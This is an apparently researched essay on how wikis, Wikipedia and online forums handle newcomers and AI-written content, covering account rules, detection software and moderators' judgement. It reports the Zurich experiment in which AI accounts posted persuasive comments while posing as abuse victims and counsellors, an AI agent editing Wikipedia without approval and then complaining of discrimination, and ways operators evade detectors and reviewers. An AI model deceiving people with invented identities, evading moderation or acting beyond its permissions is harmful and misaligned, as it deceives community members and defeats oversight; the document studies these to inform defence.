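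The average wiki gained active editors for three or four years and then lost them. Newcomers became less likely to stay as a wiki aged, whatever the calendar year. Newcomers who had an edit reverted had roughly half the odds of staying, almost exactly as on Wikipedia. Longer-standing editors were less likely to have their changes to policy pages reverted, and those pages became harder to change. Because the wikis declined at similar ages but on different dates, Facebook and smartphones are unlikely to be the main cause.

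The replication could not reliably test the effects of automated rejection because bots rarely reverted anyone on these wikis. The researchers had no record of deleted pages, and they did not judge which newcomers were acting in good faith because many of the wikis covered unfamiliar subjects in languages they could not read. They also warn against drawing causal conclusions.

Some of their results weaken the case against Wikipedia's defences. These wikis rejected far fewer newcomers than Wikipedia did and had almost none of its machinery, yet they rose and fell in much the same way. Rejections stayed level for most of a typical wiki's life and rose again in the fourth year, at about the time the number of editors began to fall, so rejections may have been a symptom of decline as well as a cause. The Collective concedes in its post that no existing research, including its own, explains the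 pattern satisfactorily.

Benjamin Mako Hill, one of the three researchers, still blames growing barriers. He argues that the easy tasks have not simply run out, since people keep making more attempts to contribute while getting a contribution accepted becomes harder (University of Washington, 2025). Attempts are the right measure because a site with nothing left to do should attract fewer of them. Rejection probably deepened and prolonged a decline that Wikipedia would have had in some form anyway.

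### What wikis lose by requiring accounts

As much as 97% of vandalism on Wikipedia comes from people without accounts, and editors have repeatedly proposed making everyone register. Wikipedia has always refused, but some of Wikia's wikis made the change. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) used those wikis to measure its effect.

They studied 136 wikis whose administrators had switched off editing without an account. The change took effect suddenly, and a search of a tenth of the sample found no sign that anyone had announced it beforehand. Hill and Shaw estimated each wiki's own trend over about eight weeks before the change and eight weeks after it, then looked for a jump at the moment of the switch. They counted an edit as bad if someone later reverted it completely, and used two measures of good work. One was the number of edits that nobody reverted. The other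 counted how many words survived the next seven changes to a page, so that a new paragraph would weigh more than a comma. For a typical wiki in the sample, they estimated these weekly figures:

| | Account optional | Account required | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.64 | 8.12 | +22% |
| Reverted edits | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
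| Surviving words, counted once per later version | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The requirement worked well against bad edits, preventing 34 a week on a typical wiki, but it also prevented 208 good ones, or about six for each bad one. That trade would make sense only if one bad edit did more harm than six good ones did good. That might be true of a page of medical advice, but probably not of a video game guide, where a volunteer can undo a bad edit with a click.

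People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the new rule only required them to log in. Their unreverted edits fell by about 37%. Hill and Shaw attribute this to the loss of strangers' edits, which had given the regulars something to respond to, such as a new fact to check or a clumsy sentence to fix.

Good edits fell on 86 wikis but rose on 50, and reverted edits fell on 102 and rose on 33. The number of first-time accounts fell on slightly more wikis than it rose on, so a few large increases may account for the average gain. Administrators also chose when to introduce the requirement. If some did so during a wave of vandalism, part of the fall in bad edits would have happened anyway, and the requirement achieved a little less than the table suggests. Deleted pages are also missing from the data, which makes the requirement look less effective than it was.

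Creating an account is free and takes a minute or two, yet requiring one reduced good edits on the typical wiki by a third. MetaFilter charged $5 to join, and nobody counted the contributions it lost as a result. The comparison is imperfect because a wiki, unlike a discussion site, depends on small corrections from passers-by, but it suggests that communities underestimate how much even a mild entry control turns away.

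### Telltale signs and fast deletion

Wikipedia's reviewers had always judged newcomers partly by their prose, because somebody who wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject had usually made an effort. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes an event where Sage Ross, a longtime editor, explained that AI models had made good prose an unreliable sign of effort. Wiki Education is a charity that helps university classes write for Wikipedia. Ross added that people promoting a product or a cause used to find the encyclopedia's neutral tone hard to imitate. Now they can produce it in bulk, and they have begun to target even obscure articles because chatbots quickly pick up what Wikipedia says.

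In December 2023 a few editors noticed that several odd articles had the same stylistic quirks. One of them, Ellia Lebleu, told 404 Media in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that they could reproduce the style with ChatGPT. The editors set up WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers look for AI-generated text, check it, and repair or remove it.

At first they could search for stock phrases such as "stands as a testament" and for closing sections on why the subject mattered. According to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), the clues had become structural by 2025, such as too many groups of three, and they counted only when several appeared together. Volunteers also looked at behaviour, since nobody writes five long articles in five minutes. (Le Fil IA's piece is itself an AI-written summary of an interview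 with Lebleu, so it is a weak source for the details.)

The volunteers published their observations as a page called "Signs of AI writing". In Taiwan, 林 (2026) reported in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that the page is offered as advice, not policy, because people also write in these ways. Anyone can read the page and tell a model to avoid everything on it, so the list is best at catching people who made no attempt to hide their use of AI.

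In August 2025 Wikipedia began letting administrators quickly delete pages that showed clear signs of being machine-generated. Deleting an article usually takes a week of discussion. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes one supporter as saying that reviewers were "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". 林 notes that a high score from AI-detection software does not justify a fast deletion by itself, and that an administrator still has to look at the page.

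There is some evidence that AI-detection software rarely flags human writing by mistake. Before adopting the detector Pangram, Wiki Education ran years of old student work through it, and it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The test covered only students' prose and did not measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Some later hits came from AI text that Wikipedia's volunteers had missed and that was already in the articles the students were editing.

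Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts the AI share of Wikipedia at around 5%, compared with as much as 40% of LinkedIn, and credits volunteers for much of the difference. The Wikipedia figure comes from 2024 research on newly created articles, so it is too old to show whether the later rules worked.

### The ban of March 2026

Editors took a long time to agree on a general rule about AI. One administrator said in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) that contributors wanted change but found each earlier proposal too vague or too rigid. A narrow guideline against using AI to generate new articles from scratch took effect on 24 November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Administrators continued to face a growing number of reports about AI. On 20 March 2026 editors accepted a broader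 rule, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest small improvements to their own prose, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result. The German-language Wikipedia had already adopted a broader ban, supported by almost two thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

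The English guideline's stated reason is that AI-written text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, which is an argument about quality. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) gives another aim in its headline, protecting a "purely human-written corpus". That aim implies a human-only norm, which even a flawless AI paragraph would break.

Enforcement follows the first reason more closely. Under the guideline, style alone cannot justify restricting an editor, because some people naturally write like a language model. Reviewers should consider whether the text complies with the content policies, according to techyes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban*. If an undetectable AI participant wrote articles that met those policies, it would break the ban with each one, but a reviewer following the guideline would have no grounds to act.

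AI agents that edit under their own accounts are an easier case, at least when they are open about it. Wikipedia has long required bots to get approval before they edit. In 2026 editors blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for working without permission, and it then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). That June, Wales said Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because people could not trust it (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). He thought agents might still be useful for alerting editors to obscure news. But the approval rule affects only agents that ask for approval or get noticed, and an operator can avoid both by registering an ordinary account.

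### Checking claims against sources

Wikipedia's older rule on sources has no such gap. It requires that readers be able to check what an article says against a published source. A reviewer can apply it by opening the source and looking for the claim, without knowing who wrote the sentence, whether they meant well or whether they were a person. An operator can imitate a beginner or build up an agreeable editing history, but neither changes what is in the source.

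So far AI-written text has often failed this check. Ross said that current models could produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but "usually completely" broke down when tying a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, found at least one failure of this kind in every student text that Pangram had flagged. But Wunsch knew which texts had been flagged, and a determined reader could find a bad citation in many human essays too. In a case that 林 describes, an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French publications that had little to do with it, and the French one was about a different species.

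An invented reference is easy to expose because the source does not exist. A real source that doesn't support the claim takes much longer to catch, since somebody has to find it, read the relevant part and perhaps translate it. If checking takes ten minutes per citation, a reviewer would need more than three hours for an article with 20 citations, which a model can write in a minute or two.

Reviewers can save time by checking a few citations at random. If a share *f* of an article's citations are bad and the reviewer checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

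$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If half of an article's citations are bad, checking three of them, which takes half an hour, will find at least one bad citation about 88% of the time. If only one in twenty is bad, the same check will find one about 14% of the time. Spot checks therefore catch fewer articles as models improve, but the articles they miss also contain fewer errors. That is tolerable for a community that cares only about accuracy, but it doesn't help one that also wants human authors.

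Software can do some of the reading. A volunteer has built a tool that compares claims with their sources, though Lebleu says it makes mistakes. An operator could run a similar tool before posting, which would make the articles more accurate and harder to detect.

The rule on sources also doesn't catch omissions. Someone who wants to flatter a company can write only true sentences, cite each one correctly and leave out the lawsuits. A reviewer has to know the subject, or at least read more than the article cites, to notice what is missing. Ross's worry about promoters especially applies here, since a model can write such articles about a hundred companies as easily as one.

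People who already contribute a great deal end up doing the checking. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others do not have to clean up after them. AI has undermined this contract, along with the similar trust that open-source maintainers placed in strangers' code.

Reviewers can protect themselves by doing less for each contributor, for instance by removing a whole article after one bad citation. That is sensible when a model wrote the article, but it is harsh on a beginner who misread one source, and it would repeat what patrollers did with Huggle. 林 reports that the cleanup project's guide recommends a slower approach, in which volunteers check the sources and the editor's other recent work, then talk to the editor, explain the rules and ask about AI use if they are unsure. Cases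 that one volunteer cannot finish go to a public noticeboard.

Nobody seems to have repeated Halfaker's sampling for people who joined after 2023. It would be harder now, because the raters would have to decide whether a newcomer who pasted in a chatbot's article, thinking it would help, had acted in good faith.

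## r/changemyview: AI accounts that passed as members

Members of r/changemyview, a subreddit for argument, often can't check a claim against its source as Wikipedia's reviewers can, because much of what they offer one another is reasoning and personal experience. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician, started it in 2013 at the age of 17, and by April 2025 it had about 3.8 million users. A poster gives an opinion and the reasons for it, and must start answering challengers within three hours. Every direct reply must dispute some part of the view. A poster who reconsiders awards the commenter a "delta" (∆). The number of deltas a member has won appears beside their name, giving them a reputation that only other members can grant.

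The moderators of r/changemyview enforce civility and ban bots and undisclosed AI text. But in the summer of 2023, two of the subreddit's moderators were among the least concerned about AI of the 15 Reddit moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025). One would have accepted a post that ChatGPT had polished if the words were still mostly the poster's own. They objected to people pasting in an opinion they didn't hold, because nobody can change the view of someone who hasn't stated one. One of them expected AI to make trolling easier but thought trolls were not hard to spot.

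### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview to measure how persuasive the comments were. The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, but Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The other 13 stayed active. The moderators counted about 1,700 AI-written comments, or around 14 of the roughly 7,000 comments the subreddit received each day.

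The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned draft of the results:

1. Software skipped posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of reply.
2. AI models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model compared them in knockout rounds to pick a winner.
3. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than ten.

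For one kind of reply, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for this step. In them, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and said it need not worry about privacy.

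Many of the accounts also described made-up personal experiences. In *META*, the Change My View (CMV) Mod Team (2025) listed some of the identities they claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who received poor care at a foreign hospital. Another account argued that a "men vs women" narrative hurts vulnerable people and cited its claimed work at a domestic violence shelter as evidence, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

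One reader of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) asked why it mattered that AI wrote the comments, since the words had the same effect whoever wrote them and everyone on the subreddit was pseudonymous. That objection holds for a purely logical argument, which a reader can judge from the text, but not for the comment by the AI account posing as a shelter worker, which relied on a particular person having seen something.

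### The deltas, and a weak comparison

The researchers counted how often each kind of reply won a delta:

| Kind of comment | What the model worked from | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the guesses about its author | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after extra training on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
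| Human baseline | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters made no measurable difference, since the first two results are well within each other's margins of error. Training a model on the subreddit's winning comments, which should have taught it the community's style, seems to have made it less persuasive. That comparison is imperfect because the community-aligned replies came only from GPT-4o, while the others came from a mixture of three models.

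The gap between AI and human comments is large but hard to interpret. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI comments on those 478 posts won around 70 deltas. If AI comments on the 583 excluded posts won none, the overall rate would be about 6.6%, less than half the reported average but still more than twice the human baseline.

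The researchers also didn't assign people to answer the same posts under the same conditions. Their human figure covers all direct replies to posts, including careless ones, and some of those posts would have failed the filter for recent events. They tried to correct for this by ranking their accounts against individual members who had commented at least 30 times in a year, and the personalised replies beat about 99% of them. They also checked that quick replies alone didn't explain the result. But honest members can't pick whatever life story suits the argument, and a delta is a public courtesy that may not reflect a lasting change of mind. Each reply was also chosen from 16 drafts, so the figures are closer to what a determined operator could manage than to what most people would get from a chatbot.

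The study never went through peer review, and the researchers decided not to publish it.

### How the moderators, the university and Reddit responded

The researchers revealed the experiment themselves, in a message to the moderators in March 2025. They apologised for breaking the rule on AI but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and, after receiving its answer, told members about the experiment on 26 April. They wrote that they would have refused permission if asked, and called the subreddit "a decidedly human space". They also complained that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values, which the ethics committee had approved, to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The moderators locked the 13 accounts' comments but left them up for members to read.

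The committee's chair told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, that the committee had no legal power to stop publication and that the risks had been minimal. A university spokesperson later said the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. The researchers apologised to the members and said they would not use the data again, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands against the university and the team. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that a Swiss official was also considering whether the profiling had broken data protection law.

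Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the subreddit itself had suffered. She asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the subreddit could serve its purpose if they didn't.

### The defences the accounts got past

Subreddits can require a minimum account age or a minimum amount of karma, Reddit's running total of votes. Such rules could only have delayed the 13 accounts, which lasted for months and collected more than 10,000 karma between them. Slashdot and r/NoSleep relied on members to vote down what didn't belong, but members of r/changemyview upvoted the accounts' comments and awarded them deltas, so the accounts finished with better reputations than many honest newcomers.

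The conduct rules didn't stop the AI accounts, because their comments were civil and on topic. A researcher had read each one before it was posted. The accounts did break the human-only norm and the rule against impersonation, but a moderator can't see either breach in a single comment. Each account posted about once a day, so there was no burst of activity to notice.

The researchers wrote that members "never raised concerns" that AI was behind the comments, but this is limited evidence that nobody suspected it. Rule 3 of the subreddit restricts accusations against other members, and the moderators had to suspend it before people could discuss the fake accounts openly. Anyone with a suspicion was supposed to keep it out of the threads, and the researchers saw only the threads, so they might never have heard of it. If anyone did report the accounts privately, the reports didn't lead the moderators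 to the experiment.

Reddit's own systems did best, catching 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) without anyone knowing that an experiment was under way. The company hasn't explained what gave those accounts away, but it can see things that moderators can't, such as the connections and devices behind an account. It told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure and had since improved its tools. The other 13 accounts came to light because the researchers handed over a list, which someone using such accounts to sell products would not have done.

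### Ordinary readers and practised ones

The members of r/changemyview were probably no worse at spotting AI text than anyone else. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, another team at the University of Zurich, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), showed 214 people four posts each, one as its author wrote it and three that an AI model had reworked. Participants rated the posts for trustworthiness and were then asked which ones AI had altered. They were right 49% of the time, and when unsure they assumed a human author. This task is harder than spotting text written entirely by a model, because real people wrote the original posts. More worryingly for a debating forum, participants gave the highest ratings to versions in which the model had added a new idea.

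Readers do only slightly better with fully AI-written text. In one study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Training seems to help little. In earlier work summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), untrained readers scored 50–52% and trained ones about 55%, though the training study used GPT-3, a model from 2020.

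People who regularly wrote with AI were much better at recognizing AI-written articles in a study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. The researchers paid people to label magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words, half of them AI-written. Four readers who rarely used AI, or never wrote with it, caught 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled more than half of the human ones as AI, though they felt confident. Five people who regularly used AI for writing caught 93% and mislabeled about 4% of the human articles. The majority verdict of those five was wrong on one article out of 300.

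The inexperienced readers tended to take any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced ones knew which words the models overused, and they noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The researchers had given them no training or feedback. After the first of the five did well, the researchers recruited the other four for their habits, and all four also did well, so the result wasn't just luck in finding one exceptional reader.

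The group's majority verdict was still right every time in the last round, when the AI articles came from a newer model instructed to sound human. Individuals were less reliable. One of the five caught none of those AI articles, and another mistook 23% of the human authors in that round for AI. A moderator working alone might make either mistake.

It's unclear how far this applies to Reddit. Russell and colleagues made no claim about social media posts, which are shorter and less polished, and the models they tested are now about two years old. They also paid each reader $2 per text. At that rate, having five practised readers check r/changemyview's 7,000 daily comments would cost $70,000 a day. Paying less for short comments would reduce the cost, but a volunteer team still couldn't afford it.

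### Detection software on long texts

The best commercial detectors are now very accurate on long, unedited text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts from before 2022 and a set of AI texts from newer models, and neither made a mistake. But the human sample was small enough that a detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on it.

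The two detectors disagree more on real publications, where people may have mixed their own writing with a model's. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 newspaper articles and found 118 disagreements. In 108 of these, Pangram flagged the article as AI and GPTZero labeled it human. Nobody knows which was right. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely flagged essays written before ChatGPT existed, but made many more such errors when the label "mixed" also counted as AI.

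Disguising AI-written text lowers software's detection rate more than it lowered that of Russell's readers. On the disguised articles in that study, the version of Pangram built to resist disguise caught 97%, while GPTZero caught 47% and Binoculars, a free detector, caught 7%. That version of Pangram also flagged three of the 30 human-written articles in the same batch.

Light editing is even harder to detect. The tests in *SnapJudge* (2026) included human passages that a model had polished slightly, and the best of six detectors caught only 13% of them. These misses matter less because a post whose grammar a model has tidied still comes from a person, and the r/changemyview moderator of 2023 would have allowed it.

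### Short comments

Short texts are the larger problem for a discussion site. One common type of detector scores how predictable a text is to a language model and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that scores for human writing vary more as texts get shorter, so a threshold set on long texts can wrongly flag many more people on short ones. It proposes letting the software answer "not enough text". A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a fiction subreddit, had run into this problem in 2023 with a tool that flagged every poem.

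Detectors vary widely in how well they handle short texts. The best of the eight methods in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) caught 80% of AI texts of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), 63% at 128 tokens and 40% at 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cutting texts to 50 words reduced the share of AI texts one detector caught from 72% to 32%. Another detector caught more AI texts after the cut, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. SnapJudge's detectors, built for scientific writing, did far better, catching more than 88% of AI prose passages under 100 words while flagging one human passage in a thousand.

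When AI comments are rare, how often a detector wrongly flags human comments matters more than how many AI comments it catches. Suppose r/changemyview gets 7,000 comments of about 100 words in a day, and only the experiment's 14 are AI. A detector that catches 63% of AI comments and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would flag about 9 AI comments and 349 human ones, so a flagged comment would have about a one in 40 chance of being AI. If the SnapJudge figures held for debate comments, moderators would have about 12 AI comments and 7 human ones to check that day, few enough to sort through by hand.

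Nobody seems to have tested whether they would hold. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), which used Reddit and Telegram messages, provides the closest evidence. It also found that longer texts were easier to detect and that text from larger models was harder to detect. The Zurich accounts ran on models from 2024, and an operator starting today would have much stronger ones.

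A moderator can also look at everything an account has written. The 13 accounts averaged about 130 comments each. With the 5% detector, a typical human account with that many comments would collect six or seven flags, and an AI account about 80. But a detector's mistakes aren't random, because it will repeatedly flag someone whose natural style resembles a model's. If they were random, even a mediocre detector would easily separate the two kinds of account. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector flagged 1.7% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.2% of other users' posts, all cut to 300 words. The gap is small, but a wrong accusation can drive a member away.

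Pooling also requires a comment history, but a community that screens newcomers has to judge them by their first comment, which may be only 50 words long.

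## AskHistorians, LessWrong and Woof.group: judging whether a newcomer is human

r/changemyview let newcomers comment at once, but some communities read what a newcomer has written before they let them in or leave their words up. Their reviewers now have to judge whether a person wrote it, often from a paragraph or less.

### The application question at Woof.group

Woof.group is a social network for about 600 queer people who are into leather. It runs on Mastodon, free software that lets independent servers exchange posts. Kyle Kingsbury, who blogs as Aphyr, helps run Woof.group. Applicants have to write a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to leather, kink or BDSM.

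Aphyr's *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* (2025) explains that before the server asked this question, straight people kept wandering in and signing up. The question also showed that an applicant could read, which helps when moderators need to talk to someone later, and it kept spammers out. In almost six years the server had only a handful of spam accounts.

Then an account named mrfr applied. Its application mentioned consent, power exchange and classic leather gear, and was written in full sentences. Kingsbury thought the phrase "I'm a queer person" was oddly general, since applicants usually describe themselves more precisely, and the prose seemed slightly AI-generated. But some real applicants write that way too, so Kingsbury approved it. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries.

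The name mrfr stood for Market Research Future, a company that produces such reports. Other servers had also received applications from mrfr. On loud.computer, which has seven users, mrfr claimed to be a creative thinker who loved experimental art. On ni.hil.ist, it said it liked irony and existential reflection, and the moderators turned it down. Kingsbury suspects that the company or a contractor had an AI model look at each server and write an application to match. A person could have done this too, but would have seen that a server with seven users was not worth advertising on.

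The campaign's accounts also all had the same name and linked to the same website, so administrators who compared notes soon recognised the campaign. They advertised immediately, without first pretending to be ordinary members. An operator could easily fix all these mistakes. Kingsbury does not think moderators could then reliably tell an autistic member with a passion for battery technology from a program that posts about bondage and occasionally about batteries.

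The question had worked because answering it took a little effort. Somebody who wanted to join could answer it in a minute or two, but a spammer with thousands of sites to cover did not have time to read each one and write a reply. With an AI model, a spammer can now do both with almost no effort.

### Approving suspects so that they can appeal

Hachyderm, a larger Mastodon server, reported a wave of similar sign-ups in the same summer. According to Hachyderm's *A Minute from the Moderators* (2025), most bots used to look like bots, but more and more now gave plausible reasons for joining. The moderators suspected AI in many cases and could confirm it in some, but noted that a simple script might produce similar results.

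Woof.group's moderators dealt with doubtful applicants by approving the account and then freezing or suspending it. Mastodon gives moderators no way to undo a rejected application, but people can appeal against a freeze, so moderators can correct a mistake. If an applicant claimed to be moving from another server, the moderators messaged the old account to check. Applicants could also name a member who knew them, and the moderators would ask that member privately to confirm it.

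These checks rely on something outside the application, such as an older account or a friend. They do little for someone who has neither, who looks much like a bot. They also have not ended the problem across the network. At the April 2026 FediForum session *Stefan's Awesome Admin Tool for automated spam account management and other stuff*, notes from the mid-size server toot.wales recorded that a relatively large moderation team was still not catching everything as quickly as it would like.

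### A thousand applicants

Suppose that 1,000 applicants try to join a community, and 50 of them are AI accounts. The reviewers catch 80% of the AI accounts, which would be a good rate for short texts. They also reject 5% of the people, who are false positives because the reviewers have mistaken them for AIs or for people using AI. Now suppose that the next 1,000 applicants include 500 AI accounts and the reviewers are just as accurate.

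| | 50 of 1,000 are AI | 500 of 1,000 are AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI accounts rejected | 40 | 400 |
| People rejected | 48 | 25 |
| AI accounts admitted | 10 | 100 |
| People admitted | 902 | 475 |
| AI share of those admitted | 1% | 17% |
| Chance that a rejected applicant was a person | 54% | 6% |

When AI accounts are rare, most of the applicants the reviewers reject are people, just as people wrote most of the flagged comments in the r/changemyview example. When AI accounts are common, nearly every rejection is correct, but one new member in six is an AI. The reviewers might well feel they were doing better. To keep AIs to 1% of new members in the second case, they would have to catch about 99% of the AI accounts without rejecting any more people.

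Whether a suspicion justifies a rejection depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly rejecting a person does harm *L* and admitting an AI account does harm *M*, the reviewers should reject an applicant only when the chance that it is an AI, *p*, satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{L+M}$$

An account like mrfr reveals itself within hours, and a moderator can delete it in seconds. If turning away a lonely person is ten times as bad as admitting such an account, reviewers should reject an applicant only when they are at least 91% sure it is an AI. In the first case in the table, a suspected applicant has a 46% chance of being an AI, so reviewers should admit it and wait. In the second, the chance is 94%, so they should reject it. If an admitted AI account could pass as a member for a year and do as much harm as turning a person away, the threshold would fall to 50%. Reviewers do not know how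 many of their applicants are AI, so they cannot tell which case applies.

An operator can also keep applying under different names. If each application has a 20% chance of success, ten have an 89% chance of getting at least one account in. A rejected human is more likely to give up. Kingsbury argues more generally that these attacks only have to work often enough to pay for themselves.

Appeals help people, but operators can use them too, and Kingsbury would not be surprised to see AI accounts contesting decisions by email. If all 400 rejected AI accounts in the second case appeal, but only half of the 25 rejected people do, reviewers who are as accurate the second time will restore about 12 people and let in another 80 AI accounts. The 12 may be an overestimate, because someone whose natural style looked like a machine's the first time will probably look like one again. An appeal does more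 good if the person has something new to show, such as a long history elsewhere.

### Wrong bans on AskHistorians

AskHistorians is a subreddit where experts answer questions about the past. Its moderators remove any answer that is not thorough, including jokes, bare links and advice to look it up. Gilbert, a moderator who studies online communities, explains that Reddit's voting favours whatever arrives first, so quick answers left up would collect the votes before anyone had time to write a good one. The moderators remove AI-written answers for the same reason, since a model can produce one faster than any historian.

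Because of this, moderators who used to assess only expertise now also have to judge whether a writer is human. Their policy permits some uses of AI and allows appeals, but Gilbert writes that they still sometimes ban real people they mistook for bots, or wrongly accuse people of using AI. Gilbert has seen how upsetting this is, and has seen people withdraw from the subreddit afterwards.

Ordinary members also increasingly accuse one another, and the moderators delete every public accusation. The subreddit does get AI-powered bots, but Gilbert says members rarely accuse them. The accused are often real experts, including a famous historian with a long record of answers there. Members most often accuse people learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities.

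Gilbert gives no counts, and they would be hard to produce. Moderators learn of a wrong ban only if the person appeals and persuades them, and some people who protest their innocence may have used AI. The claim is still plausible, because somebody who learned formal English from textbooks may well write the kind of careful, neutral paragraph that inexperienced readers take for a machine's.

An average error rate can hide this. Suppose that 95 of the 950 people in the first example write in a second language, and that reviewers wrongly reject 23% of them but only 3% of everybody else. The overall error rate is still 5%, but second-language writers make up 22 of the 48 people wrongly rejected, though they are only a tenth of the 950.

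### What Reddit's moderators looked for

In the summer of 2023, Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators, two of them from AskHistorians, who described how they tried to identify AI text. The researchers had approached them because their subreddits restricted it. Twelve looked for patterns in the writing, such as stock phrases or repetitive arguments. Six also looked at the account, for example for a sudden change in style. Four relied on knowing how people in their subreddit usually write, and four on spotting false information. A moderator of r/museum, for instance, would be suspicious of a 16th-century French painter whom nobody had heard of.

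Several of these clues work badly on newcomers. Moderators can spot a sudden change of style only in an account with a history. An AskHistorians moderator said that regulars all follow a certain genre of answer and that AI text feels different, but a first answer by a retired archivist who has never used Reddit would feel different too.

The work was slow. An AskHistorians moderator pointed out that a suspect answer takes moments to paste in but much longer to assess, because somebody has to read it to the end. Moderators of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, sometimes watched an account for a while before acting, to avoid banning a person by mistake. Six interviewees pasted texts into detection software, though they knew it was unreliable.

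Seven moderators said that AI text had become rarer after their subreddit announced a rule against it. That may be true of well-meaning people who had not known the rule. But the moderators could count only the AI text they recognised, and a rule also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. A moderator of r/news said there had "to be a lot that we're missing". Most of the others trusted their own methods. This worried Lloyd and colleagues, because experiments elsewhere have shown that people misjudge AI text in predictable ways and that these errors affect some groups more than others. They did not test the moderators' accuracy.

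Better models will remove some of the clues that a newcomer isn't human. One AskHistorians moderator expected AI to be unable to do history for the foreseeable future because it had no sense of truth. But Sage Ross, writing about Wikipedia, noted that by 2026 models could get the facts right.

### LessWrong's rejected posts

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A staff member reads each new user's first post or comment before it appears. Since the spring of 2023 the site has published the submissions it rejects, usually with the reason. *[New] Rejected Content Section* presents this as a solution to two problems. Letting weak posts through for members to vote down wasted many people's time, and blocking them in private meant nobody could catch the staff's mistakes. The staff added that newcomers could now be bolder, since a rejection with some advice hurts less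 than many downvotes.

The standard reasons for rejecting posts in 2023 were nearly all about quality, and none concerned who or what had written the post. They included ignoring earlier discussion of the subject, muddled reasoning, an introduction that did not state the point, and beginners' thoughts about AI.

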